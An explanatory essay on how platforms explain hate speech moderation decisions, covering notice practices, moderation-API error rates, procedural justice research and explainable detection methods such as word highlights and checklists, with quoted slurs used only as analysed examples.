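# Explaining Hate Speech Moderation Decisions Instead of Only Removing Content

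## What users are told when a post is flagged as hate speech

Content moderation is how an online platform decides whether to keep a post up, show it to fewer people, label it or remove it. Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans a person or group because of an identity characteristic such as religion, ethnicity or gender. It is especially hard to moderate because the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. Platforms usually remove or hide hate speech, often giving the author little or no explanation. Explanatory hate speech detection is a proposed approach in which software flags a post and also identifies the words or claims behind the flag, the group they target and why they count as hateful. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built one such system for English, French and Greek, described in *Explain the Flag*.

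### What counts as hate speech

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. Liartis and colleagues, like earlier researchers, use a working definition from the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, which describes it as communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group "on the basis of who they are". The grounds include religion, race and gender, and the UN adds others such as disability, language and sexual orientation. Cartoons and gestures can also qualify. The definition excludes remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders or the tenets of a faith.

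Liartis and colleagues generally do not count profanity ("the bloody train is late again") or personal insults ("You drive like an idiot") as hate speech unless the abuse is based on identity. They also count identity-based abuse that contains no rude words, such as a post calling a man a terrorist because he is Muslim. Operators do not always keep these categories separate. In May 2026 the online game Hotel Hideaway removed a user's post under the category "illegal or harmful speech". The only explanation recorded in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) was "Use of profane language is not allowed."

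Illegal hate speech is narrower still. The European Commission uses the term for public incitement to violence or hatred, though national laws differ. The UN says its own definition of hate speech is not a legal one and is broader than the incitement that international law prohibits. A post can therefore meet the UN's definition and break a platform's rules but still be lawful.

Platforms enforce their own definitions of hate speech, so a user told that a post "was hate speech" needs to know whose definition was applied. Under Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads may not directly attack people over what Meta calls protected characteristics, and age is protected only in combination with another characteristic. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* lists age in its own right. The definitions differ more on sexual orientation. Meta allows users to allege mental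 illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate, while the UN wording seems to cover the same remark as pejorative language about an identity.

### One comment, from posting to notice

In an invented example, a Greek man comments "The *adelfí* missed again" under a clip of a mixed charity football match. *Adelfí* (αδελφή) means "sister" or "nun", and Greek speakers also use it as an insult for gay men, roughly "sissy". In the clip, a male player has just put a penalty over the bar, but the commenter means his sister, who did the same a minute earlier.

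*SoK* (Singhal, Ling and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fourteen platforms and more than two hundred papers, divides moderation into written rules, detection of violations, and enforcement. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the app's American operator filed with California's attorney general in April, describes the steps in more detail, so suppose the man posts his comment on TikTok.

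TikTok's software checks a comment before anyone else sees it. It compares the text with lists of keywords and their variants. Language-processing models also interpret the surrounding context, which matters for words such as *adelfí* that people can use hatefully but that break no rule by themselves. TikTok automatically deletes content when the software returns a high-confidence result, as it does for the most clear-cut violations, such as nudity. Doubtful cases go to human moderators, and TikTok lists hate speech among the subjects that need a person's understanding of context. A comment that passes these checks can still go to a moderator if another user reports it.

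Singhal and colleagues distinguish hard moderation, in which a platform takes down the content or the account, from soft moderation, in which it leaves the post up but adds a warning label or limits its reach. Meta's *Taking action* describes a similar range of measures as "remove, reduce and inform". X, formerly Twitter, can drop a post from search results and timelines, or stop the author from posting again until they delete it or appeal, according to its *Our range of enforcement options*. TikTok can keep hate-related material out of the For You feed, its stream of recommended videos, without deleting it. Removal usually brings a further penalty for the author. TikTok, for example, also puts a 90-day strike on the account and may ban accounts that collect too many.

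When TikTok removes content, it notifies the account in the app, gives the reason, and sends any appeal to human moderators. But when a video no longer qualifies for the For You feed, its creator must have analytics turned on and check that menu to find out why.

### Five messages for the same comment

Suppose a moderator takes the football comment for the anti-gay insult and removes it. The platform could tell the commenter any of the following.

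| Kind of message | What the commenter receives |
|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing. The comment is no longer there. |
| Bare notice | "We removed your comment because it broke our rules." |
| Guideline link | "We removed your comment. Please read our Community Guidelines." |
| Specific reason | "We removed your comment because it broke our rule against hate speech." |
| Grounded explanation | "We removed your comment because of the word *adelfí*. It can mean 'sister' or 'nun', but our list of derogatory terms also records it as an insult for gay men. You wrote it about a player who missed a penalty, and we took it as the insult. Our hate speech rule covers words that demean people for their sexual orientation, even when the player is not gay. A moderator made this decision. If you meant the word in another sense, tell us and a second person will look." |

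In a grounded explanation, the platform ties its decision to the post's own words and to a stated source, here a list of terms and a rule. A commenter who gets only a specific reason, that he broke the hate speech rule, has to guess how, and may write an indignant appeal about the right to mock bad penalties. With a grounded explanation, he can see the misreading and correct it in one line by saying that the player was his sister.

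Writing the longer message also forces the platform to take a position it can avoid in the shorter ones, as in the clause about players who are not gay. Liartis and colleagues count "don't be such a sissy", said to a friend, as derogatory because it perpetuates a stereotype about gay people. An earlier version of Meta's policy included a sentence to the effect that slurs do harm even when the person targeted is outside the group they refer to. The current text lacks that sentence, though Meta still bans content that describes or negatively targets people with slurs. Meta also lets people use slurs about themselves, or quote them to condemn them, if the intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post.

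The largest platforms now notify users of removals more often, though still not always. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) covers removals under all of the company's rules combined, including hate speech. On Facebook, users received a notice for just over 81% of eligible removals in the first quarter of 2024 and for over 90% a year later. The later figure is a share of about 790 million removals, so somewhat under 80 million in that quarter had no successful notice. Instagram's share rose from 79% to 95% over the same period. These percentages exclude removals that Meta treats as ineligible for a notice, such as high-volume spam and phishing.

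When users do get a notice, it mostly gives a specific reason, according to the big platforms' own documents. In October 2020, TikTok began telling creators worldwide which policy a removed video had broken (TikTok, 2020). When a channel gets a strike, YouTube emails its owner to explain what content it removed, which policy was at issue, how the strike affects the channel and what the owner can do next. In *Taking down violating content*, Meta promises to do its best to cite the part of its policies that the user broke and briefly describe why it bans such content. X labels posts whose reach it has cut. In these documents, none of the four platforms commits to pointing out the words in a post that led to the decision.

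A platform can send a user a long explanation without saying what in the post broke the rules. EU law requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict content, and the European Commission publishes these statements in a database. One TikTok statement from May 2026 gives "Harassment and Bullying" as the ground for a removal and explains it in several sentences (*Statement of reason details*, 2026). Nearly all of the explanation restates TikTok's general policy on harassment, and the rest says that someone had reported the content. It doesn't mention what the user wrote, so TikTok could send the same paragraph to anyone who had broken the rule.

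### Who reads an explanation, and what it can do for them

Most notices go only to the post's author. Bystanders, meaning users who see that a platform has moderated someone else's post, learn something only where the platform leaves a public trace, such as X's label, which both the author and viewers see. The sample that Twitter published in 2023 read "Visibility limited: this Tweet may violate Twitter's rules against Hateful Conduct", according to Fox Business' *Twitter says labels to appear on tweets curtailed over hateful conduct policy*. A passing reader who saw a label like that on the football comment would know that something was wrong but not what, and a reader who knew the commenter's sister would be confused.

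The people a post targets have their own interest in the explanation. A gay man reading the thread may want to know that the platform recognised the insult, but may not want to see it repeated in a public note. TikTok lets people who report a post follow the outcome, but someone who was hurt by the comment and didn't report it has no such record. Moderators also read explanations, but they see them before the decision is made. TikTok already has software that marks suspect items in video frames for its reviewers. Similar software for text could highlight *adelfí* and list its three meanings, which might have saved the comment.

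Advocates expect explanations to improve transparency, contestability and perceived fairness. Transparency is how well people can see what the platform decided, who or what decided it, and on what grounds. Contestability is whether users can, in practice, challenge a decision and get it changed if it was wrong. Perceived fairness is whether people think the result, or the way the platform reached it, was just.

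A platform can supply one of these without the others. If it sends the football commenter the full grounded explanation but offers no appeal, he knows what happened but can do nothing about it. If it sends him a bare notice with a working appeal to a Greek-speaking moderator, he may get his comment back without learning why it was flagged. Perceived fairness can also vary independently of both. A courteous explanation that cites a word the software never relied on might satisfy him, while an accurate one might make him furious. This matters when interpreting the research, because many studies of transparency measure only whether people feel informed, and a vague but friendly notice can make them feel that way.

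The Oversight Board (2024), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says people deserve to know why their content was removed and whether a human or a machine made the decision. It also says that on appeal, they should be able to supply context that moderators may have misread, such as satire or condemnation.

### Explaining a removal, explaining instead, and explaining first

Writers on this subject often treat three different proposals as one. The most modest is to remove the post and tell its author why. All the removal notices described so far fall into this category, as does a program at Meta. Since 2024, most first-time violators on Facebook and a growing number on Instagram have been able to erase the strike on their account by taking a short course on the rule they broke, though the post stays down. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* reports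 that millions of users have done so. Meta's *Expanding our focus on better explaining our policies* (2024) reports a 15% increase in people feeling that they understood the company's policies and enforcement better, and fewer repeat violations among those who finished the course. Users choose whether to take the course, so some of that difference may reflect who volunteers.

A bolder idea is to leave the comment up and show the author, or everyone, a note on what the word means and whom it demeans. Liartis and colleagues object to removal without justification and favour putting offensive language in context, though a platform could also attach their system's explanations to removals. Among the big platforms, X comes nearest with its visibility labels, but it also penalises authors by hiding labelled posts from search and recommendations. A policy of explaining instead of removing would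 have left up the commenter's remark about his sister, but it would also leave real insults in front of the people they are aimed at.

The remaining proposal is to explain before the post is published, while the author can still change it. Meta tried a version of this after an Oversight Board case about a Russian commenter who had called someone a "cowardly bot". When its systems detected a likely violation with high confidence, Meta warned the user at the moment of posting, and the user could read the policy, delete the post and rewrite it without the offending part. Meta showed the warning on more than 100 million pieces of content over twelve weeks in 2023, according to its *Notifying Users Before Posting Potential Violations*. Users deleted the post more than 20% of the time, and more than 25% when the warning concerned bullying and harassment. These figures don't measure how many users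 reposted in milder words, said the same thing elsewhere, or would have deleted the post without a warning.

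## The argument for giving reasons, and the objections to it

Deleting a post without explanation takes a platform the least effort, but there are four arguments for giving a reason. First, whether speech is hateful depends on context, so moderators and software will get some posts wrong. Second, an author who gets no reason can't learn the rule or spot a mistake. Third, people accept a decision more readily, and follow the rule afterwards, if they think the platform decided fairly. Fourth, a public explanation also teaches other people the rule and shows the people under attack that somebody noticed. Critics dispute all four arguments, and some of their objections are good.

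### Errors in both directions

A website without its own moderation software can rent it from a company such as Amazon or OpenAI. The website sends in each comment, gets back a score for how likely the comment is to be hateful, and chooses the score at which it will act. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five of these services between March and August 2024, using about five million queries and four collections of posts already labeled hateful or harmless. The table gives the results for two collections. Many posts in SBIC (the Social Bias Inference Corpus) convey contempt through stereotypes and hints, while HateXplain consists of short posts with more open abuse.

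| Service | SBIC: harmless posts flagged | SBIC: hateful posts missed | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 12.9% | 25.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 50.3% | 22.4% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 32.0% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 9.0% | 53.4% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
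| Perspective (Jigsaw, a Google sister company) | 21.8% | 55.0% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

On HateXplain, every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts. On SBIC, two services missed more than half of the hateful posts. The services seemed to do better on a collection of longer comments, which give more context. Amazon flagged 7.5% of the harmless comments there and missed 8.1% of the hateful ones.

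Hartmann and colleagues then hid words in the misjudged posts to see how the score changed. Words such as "gay" and "jews" raised the hate score of harmless sentences, and cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the score of hateful ones. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people, although half of the posts were harmless. The services also tended to flag posts by people who were arguing against hate speech or using a slur about themselves.

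Some of these errors are debatable. When the researchers reread a sample, they sided with the software on 2% to 13% of its supposed false alarms, depending on the service. A customer who sets a different cut-off will get different rates, and newer models may do better. But the case for giving reasons doesn't depend on error rates this high. If only 1% of the roughly 790 million Facebook removals that qualified for a notice in early 2025 were wrong, Facebook made nearly eight million mistakes in three months.

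Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues in *Governing Online Speech* that moderation will always involve error, so the useful questions are how much error is reasonable and which kind to prefer. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) goes further and says that giving users ever more rights to individual review produces "accountability theatre". In Douek's view, the most important decisions come before anyone posts, such as when a platform designs its detection systems or decides how cautious they should be.

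The audit strongly supports this objection. A gay user whose harmless comment disappears can't tell from one notice that the software counts the word "gay" against thousands of other comments. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Content moderation needs auditing at scale, starting with Israel and Palestine* similarly points out that a company can enforce neutral rules very differently on different groups. Notices to authors also cover only the posts that a platform acted on, so nobody is notified about the hateful posts that the software missed. On Justin Hendrix's *The Sunday Show* (2022), Douek said that the Oversight Board had received 20 appeals from people who wanted their own content back for every one from somebody who wanted another person's content taken down. Douek sees no reason to think that Facebook is 20 times worse at removals than at leaving things up.

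Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied to Douek in the same law review. *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* argues that individual decisions are components of the system and that protections for users complement wider reform. Klonick also worries that treating the two as alternatives could undo protections that advocates fought hard to get. This seems right as far as it goes, and a grounded explanation may also help with the systemic problem. If each notice named the words that led to the removal, an auditor could count how often "gay" was the only word, which is impossible when notices say only "hate speech". The count would be worthless, though, if the notices cited words that had played no part in the decision.

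### What an author can learn from a reason

*Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 10,487 people whom Twitter had told within the previous month that their tweets broke its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm. A quarter either thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure. Asked why they had posted the tweet, about a third said they had thought it was appropriate, 18.5% said they were defending themselves or someone else, and 1.6% said they wanted to harm someone. The last figure is surely too low, since few people admit to malice and only 5.6% of those who saw the invitation started the survey. Still, giving a reason could help people who thought their tweet was appropriate.

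However, the reason has to include enough detail. In New Public's *Social media punishment does not need to be a Kafkaesque nightmare*, a TikTok user who mostly watched videos describes losing an account under the company's "Youth Safety and Well-Being policy". The user emailed to ask about it, got a form reply and never learned what the offence was. TikTok gave a specific reason by naming a rule, but the user still couldn't tell whether the ban was a mistake.

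A notice can also leave out who asked for the removal. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) points out that governments sometimes ask platforms to take down lawful posts under the platforms' own rules, and that usually neither the government nor the platform tells the user. The user may then be unable to challenge the request, or may never learn that a government is watching.

One objection to giving reasons is that hostile users will learn from them too. If a platform tells a man that it removed his post because of a particular slur, he can respell the slur. Security teams at platforms withhold their methods for this reason, according to the blog Pluralistic (2022). The economists Kominers and Shapiro (2024) note in *Content Moderation with Opaque Policies* that publishing a platform's full policy could help bad actors find its weak spots. When Twitter released part of its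 recommendation code in 2023, it held back the parts it thought would weaken its defences if published.

But a grounded explanation contains much less than a full policy. It quotes the author's own words and a rule the platform has already published, without revealing the score at which the software acts or what data it has on the account. Respelling also seems to be a minor way past the filters. When Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of the hateful posts that the five services missed, altered spellings accounted for 3% or less, and hints and stereotypes for 19% to 28%. Those posts came from existing collections, so they can't show what people do after reading a notice. The worry is stronger when a platform acts on behaviour, such as a group of accounts swarming one person, because an honest explanation would have to describe the pattern the platform detected.

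Cost is a more ordinary objection. In the interview with Hendrix, Douek says that telling users more about which hate speech rule they broke, and giving them a human reviewer on appeal, would be expensive and slow everything down, perhaps without any benefit. If a person spent one minute writing an explanation for each of those 790 million Facebook removals, the work would take about 13 million hours, or some 26,000 people working full time for the quarter. Meta reported 15,000 reviewers in 2023, according to Kominers and Shapiro, and a typical contract moderator already reviews hundreds of items a day, with a few seconds for each.

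Software can write the text instead. The smaller language models that Liartis and colleagues tested run on a single commercial graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Someone still has to check the explanations, though, and a platform can't check them all. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* suggests focusing on permanent bans, because people see them as the most serious penalty. It calls for the fairest process a platform can manage, with mandatory human review for established accounts and an appeal that has a deadline.

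### Fair treatment, defiance and false comfort

The claim that people follow decisions they think are fair comes from procedural justice theory, which the psychologist Tom Tyler developed through research on courts and the police. According to the theory, people judge how an authority reached a decision separately from the decision itself, and they will put up with an unwelcome result if the process seems fair. Katsaros and colleagues, who include Tyler, list four things that people look for:

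- voice, a chance to give their side;
- neutrality, meaning consistent and unbiased rules, which includes explaining them;
- respect;
- a sense that the authority means well.

People take fair treatment as a sign that they belong to the group, so they come to see its rules as legitimate and follow them even when nobody is checking.

Tyler and colleagues tested the theory on Facebook in two studies published in 2021, which Katsaros and colleagues summarise. They asked users whose posts Facebook had removed how fair the procedure was, then tracked later violations. In both studies, users who thought it fair were less likely to break the rules again. Because those users may simply have been more easy-going, the researchers added an experiment to the second study. After the removal, they sent a randomly chosen group of users a message that taught them about the platform's rules and stressed the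 fairness of its procedures. These users were less likely to post violating content afterwards than users who got no message.

Because Tyler and colleagues assigned the message at random, they have good evidence that it caused the difference. But the message was a general one about rules and procedures, and the comparison group received no message. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether explaining what was wrong with the particular post would have worked better, or whether any courteous contact would have worked as well.

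The Twitter survey suggests that the effect of feeling fairly treated is small. People who felt fairly treated were less likely to break a rule in the next 90 days, with a standardised coefficient of −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would usually mean a perfect one. Fairness, past violations and the other attitudes in the model together accounted for 3% of the variation in reoffending. Thinking the process fair was most strongly linked to feeling respected (0.64), followed by understanding why Twitter acted (0.61). The link with agreeing that Twitter had "clearly explained" the decision was weaker (0.52). These ratings all come from the same questionnaire, so an angry respondent may have marked everything down.

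Katsaros and colleagues also see a problem with applying the theory from the courts to platforms. A platform lacks the legitimacy of a state, and being treated well by strangers does little for a person's sense of belonging. Users who don't feel part of a community on Twitter may care only about whether they get the tweet back.

Some users may even resent the explanation. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea of reactance, in which people who feel their freedom is being restricted try to get it back, often by wanting the forbidden thing more or doing it anyway. A message about how a word perpetuates stereotypes could easily feel like a lecture, especially if it is long. In the Twitter survey, people who placed a high value on speaking freely were somewhat more likely to reoffend. Reactance could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that people who care most about free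 speech keep posting what they like whatever Twitter tells them. The survey also didn't compare a lecture with a plain notice. Some evidence points the other way, since Reddit users who got explanations for removals had fewer posts removed later. Procedural justice theory also implies that platforms should avoid lecturing, because people want respect and a chance to respond.

I find the opposite danger more troubling, because it follows from the theory being right.

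If fair treatment makes people accept decisions that go against them, it will also make them accept wrong ones. Douek's *Verified Accountability* describes platforms offering limited transparency to win public legitimacy. A fluent explanation can also persuade readers even when it is wrong. A platform could therefore get fewer complaints by writing nicer notices without changing its decisions.

An explanation protects a user when it is specific enough for readers to see if it is wrong. In July 2021, the history graduate Manny Marotta posted a mock news report on Instagram about Adolf Hitler becoming leader of the Nazi party a century earlier. Instagram removed it automatically and rejected Marotta's appeal, saying that the post related to "violence or dangerous organizations". In *Speech Contestation by Design*, Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) suggest that Hitler's name or photograph probably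 set off the software. A notice saying so would have made the mistake plain to any reader. Elkin-Koren and Perel doubt that court-style procedures can work at the scale of platform moderation, and propose software in which one algorithm contests the decisions of another.

### Bystanders who don't trust the platform

One in eight people in the Twitter survey said they had posted the offending tweet because they saw others posting similar things. If people learn the rules by watching others, showing the reason for a removal might teach them. Removing the post without explanation doesn't teach them the rules, and may even teach them the wrong thing, as Kominers and Shapiro show with a mathematical model.

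In the model, someone posts a claim that may be true or false, along with a detail that a reader would need in order to act on it, such as an address. Kominers and Shapiro call the detail the key. A moderator can block the claim, the key or both. The reader then acts or does nothing. Doing nothing pays 0. Acting pays the amount below if the claim is true, and costs the same amount if it is false:

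(1 − γ) + γ × (1 if the reader has the right key, otherwise 0)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the key matters. At γ = 1, a reader without the key can do neither good nor harm. At γ = 0, only the reader's belief matters.

As an example with γ = 0, a post alleges that a minority group is behind a series of burglaries. A reader thinks there is a 40% chance that this is true, gives no weight to the anonymous poster, and so does nothing. When the platform blocks the post, the reader suspects a cover-up, believing that the platform blocks such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 40% of the time when they are false. By Bayes' rule, the removal raises the reader's estimate to 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4), or about 57%, and leads the reader to act on a false rumour.

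Blocking false claims helps readers who know the platform's policy and trust it. But Kominers and Shapiro prove that if readers may believe anything at all about the moderator, no policy of blocking is safe for every reader when γ = 0, meaning that a message affects only what readers believe. The moderator can safely block a message that matters only because it contains information needed to act, such as an address, because even a suspicious reader can't use an address they have never seen.

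This supports giving bystanders reasons, but only reasons they believe, because a suspicious reader can dismiss the explanation along with the removal. The model also fits accusations against a group better than slurs, since a slur shouted at somebody contains no claim for a reader to believe or doubt.

An explanatory note is a problem for the people under attack when the insult stays up beside it. Hartmann and colleagues list exclusion, discrimination and violence among the effects of hate speech, and add that people who feel unprotected may leave a platform. This objection applies to explaining *instead* of removing, which needs its own justification, but not to explanations that accompany a removal.

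### Old words in catalogue records

The clearest such case comes from museums, libraries and archives. Their catalogues contain many words that cataloguers thought ordinary decades ago and readers now recognise as slurs. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Erase, Inform!*, built a tool that finds these words and explains them without changing the record. They drew up a vocabulary of 687 terms with marginalised communities, researchers and heritage professionals. Software looks for the terms, and a language model helps judge whether a word has its offensive meaning in that record, which slows the process down. The reader then sees a note on the word's history and how people hear it today. The tool has processed more than 7.9 million records. Menis Mastromichalakis later also worked on *Explain the Flag*, a similar system.

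The communities involved wanted context rather than deletion. Replacing a catalogue's old words with polite ones without saying so also hides how the institution used to describe people. Sometimes the old words are historical evidence. One professional quoted in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) wanted to keep certain derogatory terms in catalogue descriptions as examples of trans history. Creative Commons describes a continuing debate between keeping old terms to preserve the history of harm and replacing them to make catalogues less hurtful to people searching them today.

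The usual alternative is a general warning. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a large dataset of library texts, keeps the material in its original form and tells users that some of it may be racist, sexist or otherwise offensive. Like a link to a platform's guidelines, this warning is accurate about the collection as a whole but doesn't help a reader with a particular word. Writing individual notes by hand would take what another heritage professional called "an army of catalogers", so Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues turned to software.

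Very little of this applies to a live attack on a person. The cataloguer is probably dead and won't write another record, but someone who posts a slur under a stranger's photograph may post another tomorrow and try to get it past a filter. A reader of an archive has usually gone looking for old material, while the stranger just opened an app and saw the insult. Deleting the catalogue entry destroys part of the historical record, whereas deleting the insult usually destroys nothing that anybody needs. Keeping the insult online would make its target endure it so that its author or the audience might learn something.

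The comparison holds up better for posts that resemble the catalogue, such as somebody quoting a slur to condemn it, a history account like Marotta's, or people reclaiming a word for themselves. The commercial services often flagged these kinds of post by mistake. A note explaining the word would be a small burden on their authors and would give the background to readers who don't know it. The evidence from catalogues can't settle the harder cases in between, such as one friend telling another not to be "such a sissy", where nobody present is a target but a gay reader may still feel like one.

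### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, researchers should find the following, and the objections say what they would find otherwise.

- Authors who get a grounded explanation can say which words broke which rule more often than authors who get a bare notice. It isn't enough for them to report feeling informed.
- Authors rate the process as fairer even when they still disagree with the removal. If ratings simply follow whether people got their post back, procedural justice theory has little to offer here.
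- Authors who get reasons post less hate speech afterwards than similar authors who don't, ideally in an experiment that assigns the reasons at random. Reactance predicts no change or a rise, particularly among people who prize free speech. Evasion predicts fewer *removals* with just as much hate speech, so a study that counts only removals can't tell learning from better hiding.
- Authors of wrongly removed posts appeal more often and win more often, while authors of rightly removed posts appeal less. If reasons mostly lend decisions an air of legitimacy, appeals will fall for both groups.
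- Bystanders who see a reason break the rule less often themselves, and trust the platform more than bystanders who see only a gap where a post used to be.
- People in the targeted group feel no less safe when a platform leaves a post up with an explanation than when it removes the post. This is the prediction most likely to fail for direct attacks, and a study that asks only authors and onlookers will miss it.

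## How a system detects hate speech and writes an explanation

Systems that explain why they flagged a post as hate speech vary in how much detail they give. Some highlight words in the post, some fill in fields such as the group under attack, some answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, and some write a paragraph. *Explain the Flag* writes a paragraph and links it, where possible, to a dictionary of derogatory terms.

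### Highlighted words

The shortest explanation marks the words that pushed the software's score towards "hateful". Researchers find these words in several ways. Most current language models are transformers, which interpret each word using a weighted mixture of the words around it. The simplest method highlights the words with the largest weights, known as attention weights. LIME repeatedly hides random words from the post, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. SHAP adds each word to many combinations of the other words and averages the change in the score. Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if the model's internal representation of a word changed slightly.

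Any of these would probably mark *adelfí* in the football comment. The commenter would then know which word triggered the decision, but not whether the software treated it as "sister" or as the insult, because the highlight looks the same either way.

Much of the research on highlights uses one dataset, *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), which contains 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated rival. Crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, chose the group it targeted, and highlighted the words that justified the label, usually five or six. The three workers who labelled each post often disagreed, and for 919 posts they all chose different labels. The researchers couldn't always get the same person to label and highlight a post, so some highlights justify somebody else's judgement.

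Mathew and colleagues trained several models on these posts and compared the words each model highlighted with those the workers had highlighted. They counted a match when the words marked by both made up more than half of the words marked by either. On the resulting score, which runs from 0 to 1, their most accurate model, a version of Google's 2018 transformer BERT, got only 0.12. An older, less accurate network scored highest, at 0.22. In one post, which wished that Hitler had wiped out the Jews, BERT highlighted several of the same words as the workers but labelled the post offensive, while they had labelled it hateful.

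Researchers call an explanation plausible if it matches the reasons people give, and faithful if the highlighted words actually led to the model's decision. They test faithfulness by deleting those words and measuring how far the model's confidence falls.

The two tests can favour different methods. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on HateXplain and on posts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. On HateXplain, attention came closest to the workers' highlights, but confidence fell furthest when the researchers deleted the words that a gradient method had picked. Each method had its own trained model, which may explain some of the difference. LIME's word rankings had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with those of the other methods. Even the closest pair, attention and a gradient method,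 correlated at only about 0.45, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A platform that showed users highlighted words might therefore show different words depending on which method its engineers had picked.

### Models that learn from people's highlights

An obvious remedy is to train a model on people's highlights as well as their labels. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, did this by adding a penalty to BERT's training:

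total error = classification error + α × highlighting error

The highlighting error is the average squared difference between each word's share of the model's attention and its human mark, which is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other. Suppose people highlight only *adelfí* in "The *adelfí* missed again", and the model gives the four words 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 of its attention. The error is (0.1² + 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.2²) ÷ 4, or 0.125. It would be zero if all the attention went to *adelfí*. The number α, which the researchers set at 10, controls how much highlighting matters compared with getting the label right.

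The match score on HateXplain rose to 0.54, while accuracy stayed at about 70%. People had marked 94% of the words that the model highlighted, but it highlighted only 58% of the words that people had marked. Faithfulness hardly changed on the deletion test, where removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence by 0.42, compared with 0.45 for ordinary BERT. One reason may be that the main experiment applied the penalty to only one of the 144 attention heads in this version of BERT. That head learned to give weight to the right words, but each head calculates its own weights, so the other 143 could still use anything in the post.

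A model can highlight much the same words as experts and still classify comments badly. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) trained models on 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, half of them offensive, in which experts had marked the words that expressed a moral judgement, such as an accusation of betrayal. A model built for Portuguese classified 91% of the test comments correctly, and its highlights matched the experts' with a score of 0.84. A multilingual model got the same match score but classified only 54% correctly, hardly better than chance. Deleting the words it highlighted barely affected its confidence.

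Highlights can also come from a model that had no part in the decision. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) gathered human highlights for posts in Hindi, Telugu and English. One Hindi comment says, roughly, that whoever feels offended may comment too, since dogs are allowed to bark. Three large language models picked out "dogs" but missed the phrases for taking offence and for barking, which are very insulting in Hindi. The researchers' own system combines the words its classifier relied on with a list from Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. On a word-by-word measure, the combined list matched people's highlights more closely than anything else they tried. But the classifier makes the decision without Llama, so a user might see a highlighted word that played no part in the decision. When the researchers asked Llama to classify the Hindi posts itself, it got only 52% right.

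### Fields and checklists

Highlighted words don't show whom a post attacks or whether its author means the attack. Systems with structured fields state each of these separately. Vargas and colleagues describe one that Agostina Calabrese, Björn Ross and Mirella Lapata built in 2022. A language model first identifies which fields apply, such as the target and the protected characteristic, and then fills each with words from the post. A fixed rule derives the intent, such as derogation or dehumanisation, from the completed fields. A notice built this way could let the football commenter see at once which entry was wrong. It might read "Target: the player. Characteristic: sexual orientation. Harmful word: *adelfí*. Intent: derogation."

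Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, replace the single question "Is this hate speech?" with ten narrower ones, which they drew from legal definitions, platform rules and academic work. Roughly, they are:

1. Does the post target a person or group because of a protected characteristic?
2. Is it hostile or derogatory towards them?
3. Does it contain a slur?
4. Does it dehumanise or vilify the group?
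5. Does it blame the group for society's problems?
6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten or wish harm?
8. Does it encourage or endorse violence?
9. Does the author mean it, or is the author quoting, reporting or joking?
10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

A language model answers each question without access to its other answers, writing a short justification and then "yes" or "no". The verdict on the whole post comes from a decision tree rather than the language model. The tree is a small flow chart that the researchers fit to posts people have already labelled.

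One post says that an experience taught its author that "women ain't shit". The tree checked whether the post contained a slur (yes), whether the author meant it (yes), whether it threatened harm (no), whether it dehumanised women (yes) and whether it blamed them for society's problems (no). It then classified the post as hateful with a score of 0.60, meaning that people had labelled as hateful about 60% of the training posts with the same answers. The post's author could follow every step and dispute the first, where the language model counted "ain't shit" as a slur. The phrase is a crude insult but not a slur against women.

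However, the tree's path never checked whether the post targeted a protected group, which is what makes it hate speech. Girón and colleagues found that this check had little influence on the trees in general, probably because a post that dehumanises a group must already have a target. A notice to the author should still include this information, even though the tree can do without it.

Another post calls people "dirty" using a variant of the N-word. It got the same answers, and the tree classified it as hateful, although the dataset labels it otherwise. Girón and colleagues consider the label a mistake. They may be right, but Mathew and colleagues point out that African Americans use the word every day online, and a checklist applied only to the text can't show who is speaking.

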